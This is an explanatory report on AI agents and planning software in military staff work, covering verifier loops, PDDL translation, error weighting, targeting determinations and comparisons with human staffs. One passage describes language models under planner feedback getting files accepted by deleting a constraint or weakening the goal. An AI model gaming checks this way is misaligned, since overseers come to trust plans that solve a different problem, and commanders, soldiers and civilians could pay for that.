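Real gains are smaller. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) ran LLM-Modulo for up to ten rounds on TravelPlanner, the itinerary benchmark. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 24%. Ten independent attempts at 8% would have reached 58% even without feedback, so some requests must have been far harder for the model than others. The system returned no approved plan for the remaining 76% of requests. Returning no plan is safer than returning a wrong one, but it still leaves a brigade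 with 12 hours to plan without the order it needs.

The critics in this test were the benchmark's scoring code, so any plan they accepted would pass. A headquarters has no such code for its next operation. It could use a model to write some, as Gundawar and colleagues did with GPT-4 Turbo. After small corrections, the critics that GPT-4 Turbo wrote matched the originals.

The loop also depends on the quality of the model's guesses. In an earlier experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, feedback from the checking program VAL raised the model's success rate in Blocksworld to 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the puzzle's vocabulary, the rate reached only about 10%, because the model rarely guessed a plausible plan.

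Language models can now solve many planning puzzles, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro fails on about a third of the hard ones, so there is still a strong case for checking their plans with a separate verifier.

### The model translates and a planner solves

In the second design, the model writes a formal description of the problem, and a conventional program searches for the plan. The usual language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the possible actions and what each one requires and changes. A problem file lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal and sometimes a quantity to minimize, such as time.

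A constraint solver suits the crossing better, because the problem is mostly arithmetic. If x is the number of carriers that use the ford, the limits are:

2 × 80 + 0.5 × (400 − x) ≤ 240 minutes on the bridge

x ≤ 240 carriers through the ford

The first limit requires x to be at least 240 and the second allows at most 240, so the third draft is the only solution. The solver has therefore shown that the timetable has no spare time, which the verifier's "accepted" did not reveal. If the ford could take only 50 carriers an hour, x could not exceed 200, and the solver would prove that no timetable meets the deadline. LLM-Modulo would simply run out of attempts. (This advantage has shrunk, since GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97% of the impossible requests in *TREK* without a solver.)

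A solver's search can take a long time. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), GPT-4 translated TravelPlanner requests for the Z3 solver, and the researchers limited each search to 30 minutes because there were so many combinations to search. Many real problems also don't fit a planner's language. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer LLM-Modulo for that reason, though they concede that when a problem does fit, a conventional planner can use orders of magnitude less computation.

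### The model calls a scheduler or simulator

In the third design, the agent stays in charge and runs other programs as tools. It might send the vehicle list to a scheduler, then simulate a 15-minute breakdown on the bridge. The simulator would show the last vehicle crossing at 10:15, and the agent could recommend asking the division for a later deadline.

Letting the agent call the tool itself is the most flexible design, but it offers the weakest guarantee. The agent decides when to call the tool, which numbers to send and whether to use the result. *SPL* (2026) tested ten models, most of them small, on handing mathematical work to algebra software. The best model produced a complete, machine-verified chain of steps in 93% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 85% and the worst model in 32%. The test covered mathematics rather than planning, but a scheduler's output would also be useless to a staff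 if the agent sent it the wrong vehicle list.

### Results on travel and classical planning

Recent systems do much better than the 2024 ones, though not always because of the planning software. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write PDDL using only a planner's feedback. It solved 71% of the problems in four PlanBench domains, ranging from 98% in Blocksworld to 56% in Gripper. GPT-4o with an older translation method averaged 35.5%.

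The agent system in *AutoRefine* (2026) passed 145 of 180 TravelPlanner requests. Removing its rule checks lowered that to 143, a difference well within chance. The checks seemed to help a little on the hardest 60 requests, where the system passed 48 with the checks and 44 without them. The planner in *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026), which combines neural and symbolic methods, solved 596 of 600 Blocksworld puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 587, so there is hardly any room left for improvement on Blocksworld. The planner's main advantage was cost, at $0.89 per hundred puzzles instead of $42.12.

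| System | Test | Solved | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with critics, 2024 | TravelPlanner | 24% | 8% alone |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics, 2024 | Calendar scheduling | 89% | 73% alone |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a planner, 2026 | Four PlanBench domains | 71% | 35.5% for GPT-4o with an older method |
| *AutoRefine*, 2026 | TravelPlanner | 81% | 79% without rule checks |
| Neural and symbolic planner, 2026 | PlanBench Blocksworld | 99% | 98% for o1-preview alone |

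Planning software also can't make up for a language model that translates tasks poorly. The trained Qwen model solved 48% of Natural Plan's trip-planning tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 98% without planning software.

### When the translation changes the problem

Suppose the model leaves out the rule that tanks must cross alone. The bridge limit then becomes 0.5 × 480 ≤ 240, which is true, so the solver accepts the timetable that the verifier rejected in the first draft. The solver is working correctly, because a verifier or solver proves only that a plan fits the model it is given. The error is in the model, which describes the bridge incorrectly.

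Measurements of how often this happens vary widely. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, language models write PDDL with correct syntax more than 96% of the time, but only 25% to 34% of their translations on Planetarium, a benchmark for this task, had the right meaning. By those figures, at least 64% of the translations that a planner could read described the wrong problem. Planetarium dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

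The rate was much lower for the trained Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues report that 70.8% of its attempts succeeded but only 66.3% were also faithful to the original task, so about 6% of its successes solved a different problem. If a staff translated five parts of the bridge plan separately at that rate, there would be a 28% chance that at least one solution solved the wrong problem.

Feedback from the planner can encourage these errors, because a model can get a plan accepted by weakening the goal or removing a constraint. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to keep the task's meaning when it repairs a faulty file, but the loop ends as soon as the file runs. A repair prompt in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) gives the model the files and an error message and asks it to remove the error. In either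 loop, the model could get its file accepted by deleting the tank rule.

More checks reduce the problem but don't solve it. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accepted a translation only if it had valid syntax, used the domain's terms correctly and led to a plan that passed VAL. The translation also had to pass a language model's check that it matched the original text. Accepted translations still often differed from the reference versions, especially in problems with times and numerical quantities, which make up a movement table. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Some of these differences may be harmless, since two files can describe the same problem in different ways. Translating only the goal seems easier. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found high accuracy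 on goals for testing video games, though subtle errors remained.

Military language adds its own ambiguities. Ground and colleagues ask whether two attacks that must start at the same time start when the units set off, enter the area or make contact. For the battalion with a three-hour night drive, the choice of definition shifts the timetable by three hours.

A verifier can also change the plan it checks. The verifier in *LexiCon* (2025) replaces an action it doesn't recognize with the valid action whose spelling is closest. This is convenient in a benchmark, but in a headquarters, such software might check Route 3 when the order says Route 8, and the battalion would receive an order with a route that had not been checked.

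One remedy is to translate the formal version back into ordinary language before solving it, as *VeriTrans* (2026) does with logical specifications. An engineer who read "vehicles may cross every 30 seconds" would probably ask about the tanks. The translation works much like a confirmation brief. The reader needs to see it alongside the original order to notice what is missing.

### How CADET filled in a synchronization matrix

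The most thoroughly described military planning program, CADET (the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool), is older than language models. Its development began in 1996 with funding that included Army contracts. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) explains how CADET turned a course of action into a detailed plan.

An officer entered the equivalent of a COA sketch and statement, with 2 to 20 main tasks and their units, routes and time limits. CADET then repeated these steps:

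1. It chose the task with the tightest time limits or the highest priority.
2. It used rules based on officers' knowledge to break the task into smaller ones. An artillery unit that had to lay a minefield, for example, might first need to move into range and refuel.
3. It narrowed the possible start and end times of related tasks. If one task had to start 30 minutes to two hours before another, fixing the first limited the second.
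4. It assigned units and times, and estimated routes, losses and the use of fuel and ammunition.
5. It added a likely enemy reaction and a response. If one brigade was to pass through another's lines, CADET assumed that enemy artillery would fire on it, and assigned units to find and attack the guns.

It stopped planning after the response because the developers found that further moves added detail but no value. The synchronization matrix could contain up to 500 actions and took about 20 seconds to generate on a laptop.

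When CADET couldn't satisfy a limit, it marked the problem and kept planning. Officers preferred to see the whole plan first, since they might accept the risk or know a way around the problem. CADET could also calculate ranges, workloads, and the time drones need for refueling and maintenance. According to Ground and colleagues, planners analyzing COAs manually often assigned support that was out of range or gave one unit too much to do, and those who wanted continuous drone coverage tended to forget refueling and maintenance time.

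### Nine officers grade the plans blind

Kott and colleagues compared CADET's matrices with ones that Army staffs had made by hand in five exercises, all brigade attacks. A retired officer first edited CADET's versions, changing no more than 2% to 3% of the entries. The researchers then prepared each matrix in two styles, one handmade in appearance and the other computer-made. To make a CADET matrix look handmade, they added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations.

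That produced 20 packages. Nine Army and Marine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels on active duty, each graded four packages without knowing who or what had made them. No officer saw the same scenario twice. They graded correctness, completeness and overall quality on a scale where 5 out of 10 meant typical of current practice.

CADET averaged 4.2 and the human staffs 4.4, a statistically insignificant difference. Each CADET matrix took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with an estimated 16 for a staff. The 0.4 hours include the officer's editing but not the time needed to enter the course of action.

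The test was too small to show that the two were equally good. Nine judges each graded four packages, which gave 36 evaluations, or about 18 per side. With a standard deviation of about two points, the true difference could be more than a point in either direction. The judges also graded the plans only as documents, and nobody tested them in a simulation. Some judges disliked CADET's matrices because they were so detailed, apparently thinking that staff officers had wasted time on them.

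A second trial, at Fort Leavenworth, compared two teams of eight officers, one working by hand and the other with CADET and related tools. The team with the tools finished much faster and produced plans of comparable quality. The researchers saw no sign that the tools made officers plan by rote, but with only one team per method, the evidence is weak.

Users had trouble reading CADET's matrices, even though the format was familiar. Kott and colleagues suspect that a matrix works as shorthand for one's own thinking but presents someone else's poorly. Staffs that review an agent's matrix may have the same difficulty.

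### Current military designs

There is much less public evidence about newer military hybrids. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a South Korean paper, proposes an untested design in which a language model would extract tasks from the higher headquarters' order. Other software would analyze images and terrain, and a war-game simulation would then compare courses of action by their chance of success and expected losses.

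Its treatment of the enemy shows how a guess can become an input to the simulation. A generative model would estimate the positions of unseen enemy units from enemy doctrine and the terrain, and draw them on the map with dashed lines. The simulation would start from that map, so even thousands of runs would not reveal a mistake in those positions unless the software also varied them.

### What software can check

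| Question about the crossing | Can software answer it? |
|---|---|
| Will all 480 vehicles cross by 10:00? | Yes, from the vehicle counts and intervals |
| Can the bridge carry a tank? | Yes, if an engineer has established the load limit |
| Can the artillery reach the far bank? | Yes, if the guns' positions are current |
| Does every phase line in the order exist? | Yes, from the approved list |
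| How many vehicles will the enemy destroy? | It can only estimate |
| Will the enemy blow up the bridge? | No |
| Is a timetable with no spare time acceptable? | No, that is for the commander to decide |

Verifiers are well suited to checking timing, capacity, geometry and references, provided that people check the inputs. Loss estimates look just as precise but are based on weaker evidence. CADET's developers started with a published formula, found that its results didn't match officers' expectations, and adjusted the formula until the results matched. A plan that passed this check was consistent with what experienced officers expected, but they could still have been wrong about the next battle.

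Software can enforce a judgment once somebody has made it. If the commander wants 30 minutes to spare, the staff can add that as a rule, and the solver will show that no timetable for the crossing satisfies it. The commander must then accept less spare time, send fewer vehicles or ask for a later deadline.

Enemy intent is harder to handle because predictions of it can't be tested before the battle. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that people can easily overrate a language model's criticism when no verifier exists to expose its mistakes. People can misjudge planning software in the same way. The officers who graded CADET's plans never thought the plans took too little account of the enemy, and the plans seemed to anticipate enemy actions several moves ahead. In *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015), one of CADET's developers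 calls that foresight largely an illusion. CADET worked backward from events that a human had chosen, and it could not reason about deception.

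## Weighing errors by their consequences

A verifier can list every rule that a plan breaks, but some broken rules matter far more than others. Suppose the finished bridge order misspells a battalion's name, and the agent has also swapped Phase Lines Oak and Elm in the artillery annex. Because of the swap, shells may land on the battalion after it crosses the ford. The order is 99.3% accurate, with 298 of 300 determinations right, but it would be just as accurate if both errors were misspellings.

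### Expected loss

Expected loss gives each possible error a weight. It multiplies the probability p of each error by the harm h that the error would do, and adds up the results:

expected loss = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

Suppose a misspelled name does 1 point of harm and has a 2% chance of occurring, while swapped phase lines do 1,000 points of harm and have a 0.1% chance. The expected loss is 0.02 points from the misspelling and 1 point from the swap. The swap is 20 times rarer but accounts for 50 times as much expected loss. The points are arbitrary, so only their ratios matter.

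Weighting doesn't solve the problem if the result is still one average. Khanal and colleagues split each of their test tasks into three to six subtasks, with weights that add up to 1. In a task on fixing inefficient database code, keeping the data intact has a weight of 0.20. An agent that fixed the code but damaged the data could still score 0.80. A headquarters should count critical errors separately, so that routine successes can't offset them.

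### How military manuals rate risk

Military staffs already combine probability with harm, usually in words rather than numbers. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021) has five levels of probability and four of severity, which together give a level of risk.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
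| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Catastrophic harm includes death, mission failure and unacceptable collateral damage. The manual uses friendly fire as an example of an occasional event, so swapped phase lines that could kill soldiers would be a high risk. A misspelled name does negligible harm, so its risk is medium at most.

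The manual gives rough numbers for only two of the probability levels. Without proper controls, a frequent event happens within about 500 exposures to the hazard and a likely one within about 1,000. An agent with 99.9% accuracy gets one critical determination in 1,000 wrong. If nobody caught these errors and each one killed someone, the risk would be extremely high.

The original 2012 text of *MIL-STD-882E*, the Defense Department's safety standard for the systems it buys, has a similar matrix. The current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The 2012 text treats an event as improbable if its chance is generally below one in a million. According to 2005 conference slides published by NDIA, a defense industry association, a committee working on an earlier edition took this threshold from work on munitions, partly because one in a million "seemed unapproachable".

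Joint staffs have a separate manual, the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, revised in December 2023. The Naval Safety Command's *Risk Management Guide 2026* (2026) describes risk assessment as a qualitative process that uses the commander's judgment, with numbers where they are relevant.

Categories are quick to use and help settle who must approve a risk. They are less useful for dividing a staff's time, because they lump very different risks together. The Army's matrix and the one in MIL-STD-882E both rate a frequent nuisance as medium, the same as a catastrophe of the lowest probability.

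### What makes an error serious

The harm from an error depends on the worst thing it could cause, whether the staff can undo the error, how long it is likely to stay hidden, and how many products rely on it.

| Error at the bridge | Possible harm | Can the staff undo it? | When it is likely to come to light | Dependent products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled battalion name | A radio call to ask who is meant | Yes | At first reading | One |
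| Fuel overstated by 50,000 gallons | The brigade stops six hours early | Yes, if more fuel arrives in time | When someone measures the fuel | Three |
| Enemy reserve in the wrong place | Tanks arrive before the antitank weapons | Only before the attack | At 6:30 a.m. | Ten |
| Phase lines swapped in the artillery annex | Shells hit the battalion | Not after the guns fire | At a rehearsal, or when shells land | One or two |

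Reversibility and time until discovery both affect u, the chance that an error survives until it does harm. Each error then contributes p × u × h to the expected loss. If section chiefs catch nine out of ten swapped phase lines, u is 10% and the contribution falls from 1 point to 0.1. The number of dependent products affects both h, since one wrong estimate can spoil ten products, and u, since the staff has more to rebuild after finding the error.

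Friendly fire shows why counting dependent products isn't enough. The swapped lines affect very few other products, but they do the most harm per product, and nobody can correct them after the guns fire.

### Forty critical determinations

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 300 determinations in the example brigade plan are critical, meaning that an error in any of them could kill friendly soldiers or civilians or make the attack fail. These might include the lines that control artillery fire, the load the bridge can bear and the position of the enemy reserve.

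One agent is 99% accurate on everything. A second is 99.9% accurate on the 40 critical determinations but only 98% accurate on the other 260. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one critical error is:

First agent: 1 − 0.99^40 = 33%

Second agent: 1 − 0.999^40 = 4%

| | 99% everywhere | 99.9% on critical, 98% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors per plan | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Plans without any error | 5% | 0.5% |
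| Plans with a critical error | 33% | 4% |

Most commanders would choose the second agent, even though it is worse by the first two measures, because its plans are about eight times less likely to contain an error that could get people killed.

The staff doesn't need exact harm scores to choose between the two agents. If an ordinary error costs 1 point and a critical one costs w points, the first agent's expected loss is 0.4w + 2.6 and the second agent's is 0.04w + 5.2. The second agent is better whenever w is above about 7, and most people would judge a shell landing on a battalion to be more than seven times as harmful as a misspelling. But a narrow scale could reverse the ranking. MA-Bench gives a critical requirement a weight of 9 and a slightly important one a weight of 2, a ratio of only 4.5, which would put the first agent ahead.

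A headquarters would have to test the two kinds of determination separately. To show 99.9% accuracy on the critical ones, it would have to check about 3,000 of them without finding an error, which would take 75 plans of this size. A smaller sample could easily miss severe errors, which can be rare, as they were when models repeatedly edited the same documents.

### Identity, location, no-strike status and collateral damage

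Each target on the brigade's list takes 30 determinations, and four of them are clearly critical:

- *Identity*: whether the object is an enemy gun battery.
- *Location*: whether the battery is at the recorded coordinates.
- *No-strike status*: whether the site is a protected place, such as a hospital, or close to one.
- *Collateral estimate*: how much harm the attack would do to civilians and their property.

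A list of 28 targets therefore has 112 critical determinations. At 99% accuracy, there is a 68% chance that at least one is wrong, and at 99.9% the chance is 11%. If the military processes a thousand targets a day, that requires 4,000 critical determinations, and an agent with 99.9% accuracy would get about four wrong. Some of those errors would do no harm, because analysts would catch them or nobody would attack the target.

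Accuracy is also misleading for no-strike status, because the two possible mistakes have very different results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sites near the river are protected. An agent that cleared every site for attack without looking at any would be 95% accurate. Now suppose one agent wrongly clears ten of the protected sites, and another wrongly marks ten enemy positions as protected, so that both are 99% accurate. The first agent's errors could destroy a hospital. The second agent's errors leave enemy guns able to fire on the crossing, which is serious, but an officer can still correct them.

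A collateral estimate is a number, so the size of the error matters too. Estimating two civilian deaths instead of three may not change the commander's decision, but estimating two instead of 20 probably would. The Army's manual lists "unacceptable" collateral damage as catastrophic and "significant" collateral damage as critical, but gives no figure for either. Somebody has to set those figures before a headquarters can score an agent's estimates against them.

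The consequences of a location error depend heavily on what is nearby. A 100-meter error may only waste a shell if it lands in an empty field, but it could kill a family if it lands in a town.

### Why severity ratings are hard to settle

The list of 40 also depends on circumstances. A wrong digit in a battalion's name can be harmless in a list of addresses, but in a table of tasks it can send the wrong battalion to the ford. The depth of the ford is critical if the commander chooses that route, but nearly irrelevant if the brigade takes the road. The staff therefore has to revise the list when the commander picks a course of action, and again after each major change.

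If the staff leaves two of the 40 critical determinations off the list, the second agent handles them with its ordinary 98% accuracy, and the chance of a critical error rises from 4% to 7.5%. This makes it risky to have the agent label the critical determinations itself, because an agent that doesn't understand why the phase lines matter may both swap them and label them as routine.

Minor errors can also combine. The brigade might cope if the battalion is ten minutes late, the engineers are ten minutes late, or the artillery stops ten minutes early, but not if all three happen. Adding up the expected losses from each error misses this. The Army's manual allows for it by letting a commander rate a mission as medium risk when every individual hazard is low, and by never letting the overall rating fall below that of the worst hazard.

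This objection counts against the second agent in particular. That agent makes twice as many ordinary errors as the first, but about four times as many pairs of them, averaging 13.5 per plan compared with 3.4. If more than about one pair in 28 did as much harm as a critical error, the second agent's advantage would disappear. Nobody appears to have measured how often pairs of ordinary errors do that much harm in military plans.

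Analysts can look for such combinations with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a set of slides from an Army safety office, identifies it as a technique for evaluating AI systems. Analysts first state which losses they want to prevent, such as shells hitting the battalion. They then map who controls what, list the orders that would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. In the bridge example, this could reveal that an order to keep firing is unsafe if the battalion is early, even when the order and the timetable are each correct on their own.

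Experts also disagree about which moves are harmful, as the four planners who helped validate Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' grader did. The comparison between the two agents can hold even if experts disagree a lot about scores, because it only requires a ratio above 7. Disagreement about which determinations are critical is harder to handle. The cautious approach is to treat a determination as critical if any qualified officer considers it so, but this makes the list longer and leaves less time to check each item.

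### Dividing up the time for checks

Suppose the brigade's officers have three person-hours to check a plan from the first agent, which is 99% accurate throughout. They could spend 36 seconds on each of the 300 determinations, or four and a half minutes on each of the 40 critical ones, which is enough to look up a source or redo a calculation. Assume the shorter check repairs 30% of errors and the longer one repairs 90%.

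| | Quick look at everything | Longer check of the critical 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left on average | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Plans with a critical error | 24% | 4% |

The longer check leaves more errors in the plan but far fewer dangerous ones. It also gives the staff a practical way to get 99.9% accuracy from a 99% accurate agent where errors would be dangerous.

When the checks take different amounts of time, the staff can rank them by the expected loss they remove per minute:

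value of a check = p × h × share of errors repaired / minutes

The figures below are again illustrative.

| Check | Expected errors | Harm per error | Share repaired | Minutes | Loss removed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the enemy reserve again | 0.20 | 500 | 60% | 30 | 2.0 |
| Compare the fire-control lines with the overlay | 0.01 | 1,000 | 90% | 5 | 1.8 |
| Recalculate the crossing time | 0.02 | 200 | 90% | 3 | 1.2 |
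| Confirm the fuel figure | 0.01 | 100 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Proofread all unit names | 0.50 | 1 | 90% | 10 | 0.045 |

An officer with 40 minutes should do the first four checks, which take 39 minutes in total. Ranking the checks only by errors removed per minute would put the unit names first and the fire-control lines last.

After the first check, an independent second comparison of the fire-control lines would still remove about 0.18 points per minute, four times as much as proofreading the names. But the extra five minutes of checking would achieve very little if the second officer used the same wrong overlay.

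Software can also guard against errors, so officers' time is not the only resource. MIL-STD-882E ranks safety measures by effectiveness, starting with designs that remove the hazard, followed by engineered safeguards and warnings, with procedures and training near the end. It advises against relying only on procedures and training when the harm could be catastrophic or critical. Telling officers to read the target list carefully is a procedure, while software that blocks any target within 500 meters of the school is an engineered safeguard that works just as well when officers are tired.

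If time runs out before the staff has checked every critical determination, the commander needs to know which ones remain unchecked. Under the Army's manual, a leader who can't bring a risk within the limit the commander has set must pass the decision up the chain of command.

### Steps that people should keep

For some steps, no accuracy figure justifies letting an agent act alone, partly because the required accuracy is so hard to demonstrate. If a wrong decision would be catastrophic and the acceptable chance of error is one in a million, showing that an agent meets that standard would take about three million trials without a mistake. Those trials would also have to resemble the next battle, in which the enemy may disguise its guns or park them next to a hospital to cause errors.

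MIL-STD-882E sets the amount of analysis and testing software needs by the severity of the harm it could cause and how much control it has. Engineers can't judge software by severity and probability alone, because past data can't establish how likely a software function is to fail. Software that can cause a death with no chance for anyone to intervene needs the most of both, including analysis of its code. If the developers skip that work, the program must record the risk as high, whatever the software's test scores. It is unclear how to do an equivalent analysis of a language model, whose behavior comes mostly from billions of learned numbers.

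An independent check can make delegation reasonable. If a later check catches 99% of errors, the agent needs an error rate of one in 10,000 for the overall rate to be one in a million, and about 30,000 trials could show that the agent meets it. But the check must be real. An officer who has 86 seconds to approve a target that depends on 30 determinations has in effect delegated most of them, even if the procedure formally leaves the decision to a person.

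The other reason is that some steps have no correct answer to measure against. Whether taking the bridge is worth the expected casualties depends on what the commander is willing to be responsible for. The three captains who wrote for the Modern War Institute argue that machines should never make the decisions their brigade kept from AI, such as authorizing fires and accepting risk. They base this on the view that officers are commissioned to bear command responsibility, rather than on any regulation. An agent can still help prepare these decisions, for example by listing what could go wrong at the ford. The captains want units to write the limits into their standing procedures in advance, because a tired, rushed staff will be tempted to move them.

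## Comparing agents with human staffs

An agent that gets 1% of its determinations wrong would still improve a brigade's plans if the officers who now do the work get 2% wrong. The officers' actual error rate can't be established from research on military staffs, which has mostly recorded which mistakes staffs make, not how many they make per determination.

### What Army researchers found

The broadest review, Fallesen's *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (1993), is more than 30 years old. Written for the US Army Research Institute, it covers two decades of studies, including experiments, command-post exercises, interviews with battalion commanders, a survey of Desert Storm staffs and an analysis of Israeli decisions in the 1973 war. Fallesen warns that the studies give no solid indication of how large or frequent planning problems were, though he considers them more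 than rare.

Some of the studies do contain counts.

| Failing | What researchers counted | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Staff members recalled 63% of what they received from each other | 13 battalion staffs |
| Facts without conclusions | 6 of 76 briefers drew a conclusion | Five battalion staffs |
| Few alternatives | One COA in three of seven planning cycles, and two in the other four | One division |
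| Incomplete COAs | 9 of 23 lacked a required element, usually the enemy's reaction or the chance of success | The same division |
| Late orders | 20% went out early enough for units to carry them out in full | The same division |

The evidence on assumptions and war games comes mostly from observation. In a staff college exercise with a corps and three divisions, senior players sometimes questioned an assumption, but nobody then tried to check it or planned for it being wrong. The staffs did very little detailed war gaming. Two teams each filled in a synchronization matrix so that the corps could compare two courses of action, but one team used 4-hour intervals and the other used 12-hour intervals, which made the comparison difficult.

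Officers also hold on to early estimates. In one experiment, 21 students at the Army's intelligence school predicted where the enemy would attack, then received updates with three items pointing north, three pointing south and nine pointing neither way. Their confidence tended to rise whichever direction they had picked.

In one of the most detailed experiments, reported in *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support*, Fallesen, Carter and colleagues (1992) asked 14 pairs of officers to choose between two courses of action for a division attack. Some pairs followed set steps on paper, some followed them on a computer, and the rest worked as they liked. The pairs identified only 22% of the facts that experts considered important, and averaged 54% on a multiple-choice test about the situation.

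Most or all of the pairs who followed the steps on paper made arithmetic mistakes, while those who used a spreadsheet made none. The two groups still justified their choices equally well, and both did better than the pairs without set steps. Removing the arithmetic mistakes had no visible effect on the quality of the decision, though a group of 14 pairs is too small to rule out an effect.

The 22% figure suggests that real officers might also miss many of the items on MA-Bench's checklists. But it can't be compared with the models' scores, because the pairs had a different task and checklist.

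Some of the failings in the review may not be errors, so counting departures from doctrine may exaggerate how often staffs are wrong. Thirteen of the 14 pairs reached a conclusion earlier than doctrine recommends, with no apparent harm. Five later changed their minds, four to the correct course of action. In another experiment, groups that had to pick a solution early did much better on a resource problem than groups that compared several options side by side.

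### Counts and impressions from the training centers

Fallesen reprints percentages that the Center for Army Lessons Learned compiled from exercises in 1992. Across 20 division and corps exercises, 64% of units' plans were unsatisfactory, 78% of orders were technically incorrect, and 75% of units wrongly predicted the outcome of close combat. Among brigades and smaller units at the combat training centers, 70% of fire support plans did not support the commander's scheme of maneuver. Faulty evacuation plans led to the deaths of 21% of simulated casualties.

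These figures are less precise than they look. The brigade list doesn't give the number of units, and the division and corps figures can't all describe the same 20 units, because 64% of 20 is 12.8. Neither list defines terms such as "technically incorrect".

The 78% figure depends heavily on what counts as an incorrect order. Suppose one wrong entry makes an order incorrect, and an order has 600 entries, as in the earlier example. If errors are independent, staffs that got 99.75% of entries right would still produce incorrect orders 78% of the time.

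Other observations from the centers are impressions. A set of 33 notes from 1986 to 1989 describes haphazard contact between staff sections, obstacles sited before anyone knew the commander's intent, and war-gamed options that nobody wrote down. Each note is evidence that a problem occurred, but not of how often it occurred.

Recent accounts suggest that the old failings persist, but they don't include new figures for how often these failings occur. In 2026, Harrell described divisions that skip COA analysis. An article in the defense publication War on the Rocks reports an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, because staffs present raw data instead of analysis. This finding matches the six briefers out of 76.

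### DASH-2: many options, some of them wrong

The best-known direct comparisons come from the Air Force, which held three experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Developers had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct forces during a fight. In the first experiment, average decision time fell sevenfold, according to Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist quoted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*.

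Six industry teams and one Air Force team took part in DASH-2, which tested AI tools for choosing the best available weapon for a target. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" but gives no figure for the humans.

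Major General Robert Claude gave reporters a more cautious account. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that human staff produced three COAs in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. He adds that not all of the tools' COAs were viable. The errors were subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather. A captain who took part told DefenseScoop that tools also gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message.

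The two accounts are compatible, because generating many more options at the same accuracy produces many more wrong ones. Henley mentions one algorithm whose recommendations were 70% valid. At that rate, about one of three courses of action would be invalid, as would about 1,800 of 6,000. An officer who spent a minute on each of the 6,000 would need 100 hours to find the invalid ones.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

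DASH-3, held in September 2025, was closer to staff planning. American, Canadian and British operators and the developers' tools produced courses of action (COAs) for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's COAs were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the humans' COAs. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than one.

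The gap is probably too large to be chance. The published accounts don't give the number of COAs, but if the humans had produced only 25, with 12 viable, the 95% confidence interval for their viability rate would run from about 30% to 67%. It is much less clear how much of the gap reflects better planning.

One problem is that the Air Force compared its best tool with typical human performance. If six tools all had a true viability rate of 80% and evaluators graded 20 courses of action from each, the highest score would average about 91% through luck alone. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the best human crew's.

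Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, described further limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, put them under stress and allowed them one hour. Most had experience in air operations but had to plan across several domains. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.

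Both sides received about 20 pages of guidance and data. People often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% result had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. That is legitimate engineering, but a brigade that receives an order at short notice would have to do this preparation itself, so the comparison should include the time it takes.

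Even a valid COA could need more work. One participant called some of the tools' outputs "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing COAs is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

If the best tool succeeded at each of the 13 steps 97% of the time and the humans 48% of the time, and nobody corrected anything, the tool would produce a sound plan 67% of the time (0.97^13) and the humans about once in 14,000 attempts. The human figure is far too low, since military staffs regularly produce plans that work. The steps must differ in difficulty, or people must repair many bad courses of action later. The success rate for a whole plan therefore can't be calculated by multiplying these rates.

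It is also unclear whether the result applies to agents. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which he said were a particular risk with language models, but the accounts don't identify which tools used language models. Some could have been conventional optimization software, which fails in different ways.

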